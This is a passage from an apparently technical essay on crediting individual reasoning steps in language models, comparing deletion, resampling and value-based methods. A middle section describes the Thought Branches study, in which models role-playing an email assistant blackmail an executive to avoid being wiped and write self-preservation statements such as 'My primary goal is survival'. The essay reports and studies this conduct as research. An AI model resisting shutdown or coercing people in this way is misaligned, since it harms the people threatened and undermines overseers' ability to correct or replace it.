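On the other hand, much of the text may really do nothing. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough for the right answer in at least half of the correct solutions. One of R1's solutions, to a problem about the domain of $\log x^2$, ran to 86 steps, although the first had already settled the matter. The other 85 went over the same ground again and worried about what "log" meant. (There were exceptions. A problem about converting between number bases took 45 steps, and R1 could not answer correctly without reaching the last one.)

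Even the first step may be unnecessary. Zhai and colleagues did not test whether the model could answer without any steps, so in many cases it may have been able to solve the problem without writing any. This may be true of Qwen3. In the truncation test, about 91% of its steps came after the point where it could already answer. When GPT-4o-mini was given the same openings, the figure fell to between 31% and 34%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is good at reading its own style, but it may have relied less on the text than GPT-4o-mini did.

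### Problems that need their working

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, removed that doubt by discarding problems that a model could solve without reasoning. They asked the model for an immediate answer five times and kept a problem only if at least four answers were wrong. They tested five models on competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and HARP. R1-Distill-7B, which Zhai and colleagues also tested, finished its reasoning on 437 of the MATH-500 problems. Of these, 123 were discarded, so all of the reasoning may have been unnecessary for more than a quarter of the problems it finished.

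For the remaining problems, Nikankin and colleagues changed one step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, or replacing the model's internal activity at that step with an average taken from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected the answer. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the model could recover the answer from other steps.

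If removing all the reasoning from a solution makes the answer wrong, but removing any single step does not, the solution must contain at least one concealed cause, a step that matters only once certain others are gone. If we delete the steps one at a time until none is left, one of the deletions must turn the answer from right to wrong. The step removed by that deletion is a concealed cause, because removing it alone would have left the answer right.

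In another filter, applied before the main analysis, they removed every step that gave the answer away, either by stating it or by being enough on its own to produce it, and checked whether the rest of the solution still led to the right answer. Between 29% and 67% of the correct solutions failed this check, depending on the model and problem set, and they excluded these. Deleting a single step rarely makes a solution fail, so when one statement of the answer was deleted, the others probably made up for it.

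### Searching for a core

To find out which steps matter together, Nikankin and colleagues looked for a small selection of steps that still leads to the answer. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a selection of steps in their original order, $x$ the problem, $a^*$ the right answer and $\sigma$ a phrase such as "So the answer is". Sufficiency is the share of five sampled answers that are right when the model has read only the problem and the selection:

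$$\text{Sufficiency}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}_k \text{ to } (x, \mathcal{T}, \sigma) = a^*\big].$$

Sufficiency is not enough by itself, because the sentence "The answer is −21" would pass the test without containing any reasoning. The second measure, attainability, asks how natural the selection would be as something for the model to write. It uses perplexity (PPL), which is high when the model finds a text improbable:

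$$\text{Attainability}(\mathcal{T}) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(\mathcal{T}\mid x) - \mathrm{PPL}(o\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(\sigma, a^*\mid x) - \mathrm{PPL}(o\mid x)}.$$

Here $o$ is the full solution. A selection scores 1 if it is as natural as the full solution and 0 if it is as surprising as the bare answer. The core is the shortest selection that scores at least 0.8 on both measures.

A solution with 100 steps has more than $10^{30}$ possible selections, so they used a greedy search, which takes the best available move each time and never goes back on it. They first cut the solution down to the shortest opening that met both thresholds. This was between 34% and 64% of the steps on average. Then they proceeded as follows:

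1. Start from the last step of the opening and trace back the steps that most influenced it, directly or through other steps. Widen the net until the selection meets both thresholds.
2. Try deleting the remaining steps one at a time, beginning with the least influential, and keep each deletion that leaves both scores at 0.8 or more.
3. Try the failed deletions again after each success, and stop when no single step can go.

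They measured influence inside the model, by how strongly the token probabilities in a later step respond to small changes in the model's input at an earlier one. For comparison, they ran a version in which Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text and judged which steps mattered, and another that skipped the first stage and tried deletions in random order. The average size of the core, as a percentage of the opening, was:

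| | GPT-OSS-20B | R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | R1-Distill-14B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, internal influence | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| HARP, random order | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP, Gemini's judgement | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500, internal influence | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |
| MATH-500, random order | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
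| MATH-500, Gemini's judgement | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

Ranking by internal influence gave the smallest core in every case except OLMo on HARP. Ranking by Gemini's judgement did worse than random order in every case, which suggests that asking another model which steps look important may be a poor way to assign credit.

Leave-one-out deletion would have marked nearly all of these core steps as dispensable, yet somewhere between a fifth and two fifths of the opening had to stay. The different sizes are informative too. Each search stops only when no single step can go, so if the order of deletion changes the size of the result, many solutions must have more than one irreducible core. (Some of the variation may be chance, since five sampled answers are a rough measure.)

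### One core out of several

A core closely resembles a minimal sufficient set in the NESS test, but the search may keep a step only because the text would read too oddly without it. More importantly, NESS counts a step as a cause if it belongs to any minimal sufficient set, whereas the search returns only one core.

Suppose a problem asks how many eggs there are in 17 boxes of 12, and the solution contains these steps:

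- $P$: "Ten boxes hold 120."
- $Q$: "Seven boxes hold 84."
- $R$: "Seventeen half-boxes hold 102."
- $F$: "Let me be careful here."

Suppose also that the model can add two numbers or double one in its head, but can't multiply. It then gets the answer, 204, from $P$ and $Q$ together or from $R$ alone:

$$\text{correct} = (P \text{ and } Q) \text{ or } R.$$

Deleting any single step changes nothing. A greedy search that tries $P$ first can delete it because $R$ remains, then delete $Q$ and $F$, leaving only $R$. A search that tries $R$ first finishes with $P$ and $Q$, which is not the shortest possible core. Both results are minimal sufficient sets, so NESS counts $P$, $Q$ and $R$ as causes and excludes only $F$. Either search on its own would group at least one real cause with the filler.

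The practice of removing several words at once goes back at least to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They studied models that read a hotel review and predict its ratings for rooms, service, value and location. For a review $e$ with predicted rating $L_e$, they looked for the smallest set of words $D$ whose removal changes the prediction:

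$$\min_{D} |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e.$$

The reviews averaged 120 words, too many for an exact search, so Li and colleagues trained a second model to choose the deletions. If the deletions changed the rating, this model received a reward of $1/|D|$, where $D$ is the set of deleted words. Otherwise it received nothing. An adjustment to the reward favoured deleting neighbouring words together.

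These deletions and the cores mirror each other, as the 2015 definition's causes and the NESS sets did for the three-phrase reply. In the egg problem, the smallest destructive deletions are $\{R, P\}$ and $\{R, Q\}$. Together they include all three causes, but again a search that returns only one set will miss one of the causes.

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple way to find more than one sufficient set. The method finds a set of words that is enough for a model's decision, masks it, and searches the remaining words for another, repeating this until the remaining words no longer support the decision. In one beer review, it found three separate groups of words, each enough for the model to predict a good aroma score. With the eggs, it would find $R$, mask it, and then find $P$ and $Q$.

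This still misses causes when the sets overlap. Suppose two methods of solving a problem start from the same equation. Once the search has found and masked the first method, including that equation, the second method no longer works, so its remaining steps never appear in any set. Such overlaps must be common in mathematics. The search also takes a lot of computation because it tests every remaining item before each deletion. The first pass through a solution of 100 steps takes 5,050 tests.

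A cheaper test by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, examines each step twice. They alter the numbers in the step and measure how far the model's confidence in its final answer changes, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those altered too. In both cases the model answers straight after the step, so later text can't hide an effect. The score is the average size of the two changes:

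$$\text{score}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big).$$

A step that matters only in the second condition is a concealed cause, because the earlier steps masked its effect. Zhao and colleagues call a step that matters in neither condition decorative. On competition problems, they classified as decorative nearly 60% of the steps of Qwen3.6-35B and more than 30% of those of Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model.

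But a low score doesn't prove that a step contributes nothing. If the egg solution runs in the order $P$, $Q$, $R$, $F$ and an altered step is useless, $Q$ and $R$ each score 1/2. $P$ scores zero, the same as the filler, because it gives no answer without $Q$, which comes later. The test detects backups but can miss the first half of a joint cause. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture every causal pathway.

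### What credit the steps would receive

GRPO would give all four steps of the egg solution the same positive credit. Zhai and colleagues argue that rewards of this type lead to overlong reasoning, and offer a proof that no model that stops after a finite time on average can be optimal if the reward ignores length. In their set-up, a solution needs $K$ successful moves, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The proof has a gap, because a model that can detect when it has made $K$ successful moves can stop there, after $K/p$ attempts on average, and never fail. The theorem holds only for a model that can't detect its progress. Idle steps still don't lower such a reward, though, so training doesn't particularly favor removing them.

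Crediting steps by changing them one at a time makes the opposite error and gives too little credit. In Zhang's method, InT, the model proposes changes to its own reasoning steps, and a step gets high credit only if changing it alters the outcome. By that standard, all four egg steps would get little or no credit. The same is true of all 698 steps that Zhai and colleagues deleted from R1's solutions to school problems, and the model would learn nothing from solving those problems. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) intervenes on the computation behind a step instead of its text, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its answer. Another step could mask the effect of that intervention too.

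Zero credit does no harm by itself, since it makes a step neither more nor less likely. It can become harmful when combined with pressure to be brief, such as the length penalty that Zhai and colleagues recommend. The model then has equal reason to drop each of $P$, $Q$, $R$ and $F$, but if it dropped all four it would get the problem wrong.

Cumulative deletion avoids this problem. *TrajEvolve* (2026) describes a method for agents that tests each action by removing it, along with any actions already found redundant, and replaying the rest to see whether the task still succeeds. Redundant actions get no credit. If the method were applied to the egg example from first step to last, it would discard $P$ and $Q$ and credit $R$, so at least one working route would keep its reward. The order of deletion determines which one.

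One of the paper's examples raises a different difficulty. An agent has to find a knife, clean it and put it away. It looks in two drawers before finding the knife on a countertop. The replay succeeds without opening the drawers, so those steps get no credit. That is correct in hindsight, but the agent didn't know where the knife was, and searching likely places may have been the best policy.

*TrajEvolve* and leave-one-out deletion both test whether the outcome depends on a step. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) builds a graph of which steps are used in later reasoning, passes credit back from the final answer, and adjusts the GRPO credits accordingly. The adjustment also depends on whether each step moved the solution towards the right answer. If the egg solution ends with "120 + 84 = 204", the graph leads back to $P$ and $Q$, even though $R$ would have been enough. This method is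 closer to Hall's idea of production than to dependence, and it can identify a step that the answer visibly used even when a backup was available.

Whether a backup deserves credit depends on what it would do in other solutions. The deletion experiments by Zhai and colleagues and by Nikankin and colleagues all used correct solutions, where a check often had nothing to correct. Suppose a habit of checking rescues one solution in ten. A method that gives the check zero credit in the other nine, where it is removable, will still reinforce the habit by crediting it in the tenth. But training the model to imitate solutions with those nine checks removed could teach it to stop checking.

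Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 solutions by Nemotron3-Nano-30B and trained the model on what was left. On new MATH problems, its accuracy stayed at 88% while the average length fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper's figure of 66% seems to be the share that remained.) On GSM8K, which it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

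## A deleted reasoning step that the model writes again

Most of the deletion experiments on mathematical solutions made the model answer immediately, so it could not replace what was deleted. A reasoning model allowed to continue often writes the deleted idea again a few sentences later. This is preemption, as with the plumber's letter. The rewritten idea serves as a backup, so regenerating the text after the deletion does not reveal the deleted sentence's effect.

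Such backups are common in mathematics. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives examples in which a model was given the first 75% of a solution and wrote the rest again. The new ending often reached the same answer by the same core reasoning when the original answer was right, and usually continued the error when the reasoning was already flawed. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes a harsher test on ten questions, in which the model had to continue from a corrupted version of a step. Steps scored 0.41 on average, where a low score means the solution often recovered.

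### A plan and the calculations that follow from it

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared two ways of measuring a sentence's importance. They used 20 solutions by the model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one right and one wrong for each of ten math problems. In one test, they stopped the model after each sentence and had it answer immediately. In the other, they let it continue to the end. They ran each test 100 times per sentence.

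Calculations mattered most when the model had to answer at once. When it could keep writing, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered most.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, it set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 did not reveal this rise, because it had not yet done the conversion.

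The calculations show the reverse pattern. The model uses them to reach the answer, but once the plan is in place, it usually redoes a deleted calculation. Bogdan and colleagues call a sentence "overdetermined" if the model tends to replace it with a similar one. This is closer to preemption, since the model writes the replacement only after the original is deleted.

### Removing an idea until it stays away

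In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a simulated blackmail case and added a way to handle ideas that return after being deleted. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose him.

The basic procedure has five steps:

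1. Collect 20 traces (pieces of written reasoning) that end in blackmail from each of four models.
2. Cut each trace just before a sentence $S_i$ and let the model continue, 100 times for every sentence.
3. Have another model sort the results into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.
4. Keep only the continuations whose first new sentence, $T_i$, differs in meaning from $S_i$. A program converts both sentences into lists of numbers and counts them as different if their similarity is below the median.
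5. Compare the results with those of continuations that kept $S_i$.

The first importance formula, which comes from *Thought Anchors*, is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the outcome when the sentence stays, $A'_{S_i}$ is the outcome when the model writes something else, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are the same.

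Both sides of this comparison use fresh continuations, which avoids an error that *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes. Comparing regenerated runs with the single original run can make an irrelevant early step seem important, because regeneration may also change the decisive later step.

The similarity filter checks only the first new sentence, so the idea may still return in the next one. To measure how persistently it returns, Macar and colleagues search the new text for the sentence most similar to the original. If it is similar enough, they cut the text at that point, let the model continue and search again. The **resilience** of a sentence is the number of rounds its idea survives, up to a fixed maximum.

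The second formula, "counterfactual++ importance", uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

### Planning and self-preservation

The first formula gave all types of sentence roughly the same importance, while the second gave more to planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose him. Preemption would explain the difference, because if the model soon rewrites a deleted threat, the first formula gives that threat no more importance than a remark about the time.

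Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their importance under the second formula was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail were 50% likely, a divergence of that size would mean a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding such statements to a trace also had almost no effect on how often the models used blackmail.

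Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are mostly rationalizations rather than causes of the decision, though they don't regard the evidence as definitive. One reason for caution is that the second formula removes later copies of an idea but not earlier ones. If the model has already written that it must survive, deleting a second such statement leaves the first in place. The emails announcing the shutdown also remain in the prompt. The low scores therefore show that writing the sentence adds little to what is already there, but the model might still have behaved differently if nobody had threatened to wipe it.

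### Handwritten sentences and the model's own

A test that replaces a sentence also depends on where the replacement comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts at five important positions in each trace. They did this for the blackmail scenario and for one they call whistleblowing, in which the model might report private information to others. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from the same model in a different context. To get the rest, they had the model continue from the exact position of the insertion and picked out sentences with the desired meaning.

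Sentences from the first three sources hardly changed the final decision. Those that the model wrote in place had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing altogether. The researchers also recorded the immediate reaction, within 128 characters of the insertion, and repeated this part of the experiment on mathematical problems:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect / change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect / change of plan | Mathematics: no effect / change of plan |
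|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Same model, written in place | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

(In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.)

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as the model's own, yet they barely affected the final decision. The model probably returned to its earlier plan later, which would be another case of a backup. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) gave a similar explanation when they presented *Thought Branches* at a conference: unfamiliar text triggers error correction, and the model ignores or overwrites that text.

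The model's own sentences and the handwritten ones differ in how specific they are to their context, as well as in their source. A doubt that the model writes in place can respond to the plan under discussion, as "However, that's speculative" does in one trace, whereas a stock phrase fits anywhere. In mathematics, the pattern of immediate reactions was reversed, and 32.3% of the model's own sentences had no effect, compared with 9.2% of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

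*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models made to continue from a deliberately corrupted step sometimes bypassed it, sometimes corrected it and sometimes carried the error through to a wrong answer. The paper argues that handwritten edits like these are more than noise for the model to ignore. However, when an edit has no effect, the model may have repaired the text.

### Keeping the backup out of the text

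The second formula resembles the step that identified Suzy's throw as the cause of the broken bottle, which held fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it. In the original trace, the idea was already there, so the model had no need to write it later. The formula removes the original sentence and considers only cases in which the model doesn't state the idea later either. This parallel is an interpretation, and Macar and colleagues do not describe their measure this way.

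Preventing the model from writing the deleted step again counts as holding a fact at its actual value only if the original trace states the idea once. If the trace repeats the idea later, removing the repeat is a second change. If either statement is enough to produce the outcome, the two overdetermine it, and under Halpern's 2015 definition each is only part of a cause.

Preventing a backup is also different from selecting cases where it happens to be absent. Suppose we delete the phone number from the woman's letter to the plumber, let her finish it many times, and keep only the versions without a postscript. She may have given her email address instead in many of these. The plumber can then reply by email, so the phone number seems unimportant.

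Selection can also make a sentence look more important than it is. Suppose a statement of self-preservation has no effect on blackmail. We delete it and generate 100 continuations:

| | Continuations | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The model reflects on ethics and the idea stays absent | 20 | 5 |
| The model doesn't reflect and the idea stays absent | 20 | 15 |
| The model doesn't reflect and the idea returns | 60 | 45 |

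Overall, 65% of the continuations end in blackmail, the same as with the sentence in place. But of the 40 continuations in which the idea doesn't reappear, only 20 (50%) end in blackmail. A method that keeps only those 40 would attribute a difference of 15 percentage points to the sentence, when it comes from the ethical reflection.

The resilience procedure can reduce this bias, because it cuts the text only where the idea returns and keeps everything before that point. In the example, it could rewrite the returning sentence in the 60 continuations and keep them in the sample, so the rate would remain 65%. Some selection is likely to remain, since the procedure stops after a maximum number of rounds even if the idea keeps returning. The requirement that no sentence resemble the original also favours short continuations, because long ones contain more sentences that might.

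### When few continuations remain

If the model is nearly certain of what to write, almost every replacement will mean the same as the original. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) criticize the first formula because its estimates become very unstable as the number of replacements with a different meaning approaches zero. Bogdan and colleagues had acknowledged this problem themselves, giving fewer than ten such replacements as an example of too few.

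The second formula makes the problem worse because it discards more continuations. Suppose 95 of 100 replacements repeat the original idea immediately and four of the other five return to it later. Without further resampling, the estimate would use only one continuation.

Small samples also tend to raise the score. A divergence can't be negative, so chance differences push it up instead of cancelling out. If a sentence has no real effect, its average measured divergence is about ten times as large with 10 continuations as with 100. Planning ideas are harder to remove than statements of self-preservation, so they may leave fewer continuations to measure, which could account for part of their higher importance under the second formula.

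Du and colleagues also object that a divergence measures how much a sentence changed the distribution of answers, but not whether the sentence made the right answer more or less likely. Shifts among irrelevant answers can also inflate the divergence. They prefer to measure the change in expected reward, the subject of the next section.

### Using the measure in training

A training method would at least need a signed score to tell a helpful sentence from a harmful one. Macar and colleagues used such a score in a separate experiment on hiring decisions, measuring the change in the probability of a "yes". The similarity filter also makes the choice of substitute depend on the sentence being tested, so the credits are no longer guaranteed to give the best update on average.

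Ordinary regeneration assigns little blame to a plan if the model would have thought of it again anyway. This is correct for a small update, because making one mention of the plan slightly less likely would hardly reduce blackmail. A mention at the last opportunity to write the plan receives more blame, because the model has no later chance to write it again. As training makes late mentions rarer, earlier ones should begin to matter more. Repeated updates can therefore, in principle, remove an idea that no single deletion would remove, though they may take longer.

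The amount of computation required is a greater obstacle. Macar and colleagues call it the main limitation of their approach, which they consider more suitable for analysis after the fact than for live monitoring. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence of an average solution would require 14,400 continuations. If these averaged half the length of the solution, they would total about 30 million tokens, 7,200 times as many as the solution contains. Even one continuation per sentence would require 72 times as many tokens as the solution. The resilience procedure adds another continuation every time the idea returns.

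Testing fewer positions saves most of this computation. The method in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) divides the text into complete thoughts, returns to a chosen one and generates new text from there. The model wrote everything before that point itself, so it doesn't have to continue from unfamiliar text. In *LatentHarness* (2026), a training run that completed each tested branch to a final answer took 3.6 times as much computation as GRPO alone.

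Another approach is to predict the credit and check only a few of the predictions. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), an agent's action gets the credit

$$\hat{c} = f + \frac{Z}{q}\,(D - f),$$

where $f$ is the predicted credit and $q$ is the probability of testing the action. $Z$ is 1 if the researchers test it and 0 if they don't. The test runs the task twice from the same point, once with the original action and once with a substitute, and $D$ is the difference in outcome. The credits are right on average even if the predictions are poor, provided that the predictor is fixed before the tests begin. But the model is free to continue as usual in both runs, so if it would make up for the missing action later, the correct value of $\hat{c}$ is still close to zero.

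## Credit by change in expected reward

If the model would have made up for a deleted step, regenerating the text after the deletion gives that step no credit. The advantage, or change in expected reward, also gives it none. But the advantages in a text add up to the final reward minus the expected reward at the start, so some steps can get credit even when no single deletion would have changed the outcome. If two parts of the text were each enough for the outcome, the first gets whatever credit is left.

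### Estimating value by finishing the text many times

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a second neural network to predict the value of a partial text. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that this network's predictions were poor on mathematics. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point, measured the value of each with 256 continuations, and checked whether the network scored the best step highest. It did little better than chance for most of training.

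Their own method, VinePPO, drops the network. It splits a solution into steps, has the model finish the solution $K$ times from each point between steps, and averages the rewards:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k).$$

Here $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ are the continuations from the partial text $s_t$. A step's credit is the value estimate after it minus the value estimate before it, and every token in the step gets that credit. The model doesn't train on the extra continuations, which are used only to estimate value.

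With the default of $K = 9$, a typical estimate is off by about 17 percentage points when the true chance of success is 50%. A step's credit depends on two such estimates, so its typical error is about 24 points. Training still works because the errors average out over many steps. Each round of VinePPO training took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time for the larger model and a third of the time for the smaller one.

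VinePPO returns to the middle of a solution by feeding the model the text so far. Matteson found that this restores the model's earlier state only approximately, because rounding errors depend on how the system processes the text. At tokens where the model was nearly undecided, feeding the text back in changed the sign of the estimated credit (positive, negative or zero) 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating a run from the saved state did.

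These errors seem to average out, so they should do little harm in training. They matter more when a researcher uses the estimates to pick out critical tokens. When Matteson fed the text back in, the new selections overlapped with the original ones by 34% to 90%, depending on the model and settings. Repeats from the saved state overlapped by 63% to 96%. The disagreement disappeared with software whose rounding doesn't depend on how it groups the work.

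### Scoring unfinished replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid the extra continuations. They start from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score complete replies, and apply it to every partial reply as well. Each token's reward is the change in score when that token is added:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \mathcal{R}(x, y_{\le t}) - \mathcal{R}(x, y_{\le t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ is the reply up to and including token $t$. This adds very little computation.

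In one example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The model replies "Yes" and then repeats the answer in a full sentence. "Yes" gets the largest reward, although the full sentence alone would have answered the question.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete replies may give partial text arbitrary scores. RED can still work with such a model. Leaving aside some approximations, the training algorithm adjusts each token according to the sum of that token's reward and all later ones. Because each reward is a difference between successive scores, this sum is the score of the finished reply minus the score of the text before the token. The second score is the same whichever token comes next, so it can't favor any choice. The update therefore remains right on average even if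 the partial scores are arbitrary.

This would explain another result in the paper. Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total unchanged. Training still went better than with a single reward at the end.

Li and colleagues also trained models to be both helpful and harmless, with a separate model scoring harm. In two set-ups that used PPO, RED raised the share of replies rated safe from 50% to 55% and from 58% to 65%. In a set-up that used RLOO, a simpler algorithm, the share fell from 44% to 37% while the helpfulness score rose. They attribute the fall to RLOO not keeping the two goals apart. Assigning credit more finely doesn't help if the reward itself balances the goals wrongly.

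### Why the credits add up

Suppose a text has $T$ tokens and earns a reward $R$. The sum of its advantages is

$$[V(s_1) - V(s_0)] + [V(s_2) - V(s_1)] + \dots + [R - V(s_{T-1})] = R - V(s_0).$$

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the reward and the starting value remain. RED's token rewards likewise add up to the score of the finished reply minus the score of the prompt alone.

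The credits add up to the correct total even when the value estimates are wrong, as long as the same estimate is used as the "after" value of one step and the "before" value of the next. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual credits are correct. For example, if VinePPO overestimates the value after step 3 by 0.1, step 3 gets 0.1 too much credit and step 4 gets 0.1 too little.

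Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove that advantages add up in this way whenever an action completely determines the next state. That condition holds for plain text but not for an agent that searches the web, because the search results also change its expected reward. The agent's sum therefore needs extra terms for changes it did not choose, which Pan and Schölkopf call luck. For example, if two people pick lottery numbers and one wins, neither choice gets any credit because both had the same expected reward, and the draw accounts for the whole difference in their winnings.

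### The same three phrases in three orders

The total can be divided in very different ways. The reply "You idiot, people from Norland are thieves" is harmful if it contains the insult $A$ or both halves of the accusation, $B$ and $C$. Harm counts as 1, so positive credit means blame. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of writing a harmful reply at the start, and a 50% chance once it has mentioned people from Norland. An insult or a complete accusation makes harm certain.

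| Reply | Chance of harm at the start and after each phrase | $A$ (insult) | $B$ ("people from Norland") | $C$ ("are thieves") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You idiot, people from Norland are thieves." | 0.2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| "People from Norland are thieves, you idiot." | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "People from Norland, you idiot, are thieves." | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The blame adds up to 0.8 in each reply, but the insult gets all, none or most of it depending on the insult's position. In the third reply, "people from Norland" gets 0.3 for making an accusation likely, although the insult determines the verdict before the accusation is complete.

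The starting value matters as much as the order. If the user's message had made a harmful reply 97% likely before the model wrote a word, only 0.03 would be left to share among the phrases. The other 0.97 belongs to the prompt and the model's habits, and no phrase gets it. (This also weakens training on replies that are almost certain to be harmful, a problem that a later section covers.)

In the first reply, "are thieves" gets no blame, and training on the outcome alone gives the same result on average. Once the model has written "You idiot", every continuation is harmful, and GRPO penalizes them all equally. The probabilities of the next phrases must add up to 1, so an equal penalty favors none of them, and the effects cancel over many replies. Credit by change in value gives zero immediately, which removes noise without changing what the model learns. The model learns to avoid accusations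 through replies in which no insult comes first.

### Finding the steps that change the odds

Du and colleagues used advantages to find which steps of a mathematical solution matter. They took 30 problems from each of six collections and had small Qwen3 models write ten solutions to each problem. In most of their analysis, a continuation counts as a success if it reaches the same final answer as the original solution, even if that answer is wrong. This identifies the steps that led the model to the answer it gave.

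They sampled 50 continuations from every step, but even this is too few to judge a step from its immediate neighbors. Comparing two sets of 50 reliably detects only a difference of about 28 percentage points, and detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 392 continuations from each position. Du and colleagues therefore assumed that the chance of success mostly stays level and occasionally jumps. If it stays level for 25 steps, they can pool 1,250 continuations. Their procedure has four stages:

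1. Record the share of continuations from each step that reach the original answer.
2. Search this series for changepoints, where the share moves to a new level and stays there.
3. Keep a changepoint only if the probability that the jump exceeds 10 percentage points is at least 95%.
4. Discard it if the data can't pin the jump down to a single step.

They call the remaining steps "consequential." When they ran the procedure on half of the continuations and checked the results on the other half, 97% to 99% of the consequential steps held up. When they instead compared neighboring steps directly, only 10% to 36% of the steps they picked out held up.

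Consequential steps made up about 2% of all steps for the smallest model, and about 0.5% when it used thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second time, it questioned the coordinates of a particular point and found a wrong sign, and its chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

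The other 98% of steps may still have contributed. A solution whose chance of success climbs from 10% to 100% in 18 equal steps has no consequential step by this definition, though their credits add up to 0.9. In simulations, the procedure also wrongly attributed a steady climb over five steps to a single step 81% of the time.

Du and colleagues also tracked how the chance of a correct answer changed over each solution. In some solutions it was high throughout, with at least 32 of the 50 continuations correct at every step. Thinking mode raised the share of such solutions from 24% to 61% for the smallest model. This excludes the longest 19% of thinking-mode solutions, but even if none of those qualified, the share would still be about half. Without thinking mode, the share rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. They conclude that thinking and scale help mainly because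 the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins to answer.

The value at the first step already includes the effect of all the reasoning the model is about to write. A high value therefore means that the model will probably get the answer right, not that it could do so without the reasoning. The same model did much worse without thinking mode, so the reasoning as a whole made a large difference, even though hardly any single step did.

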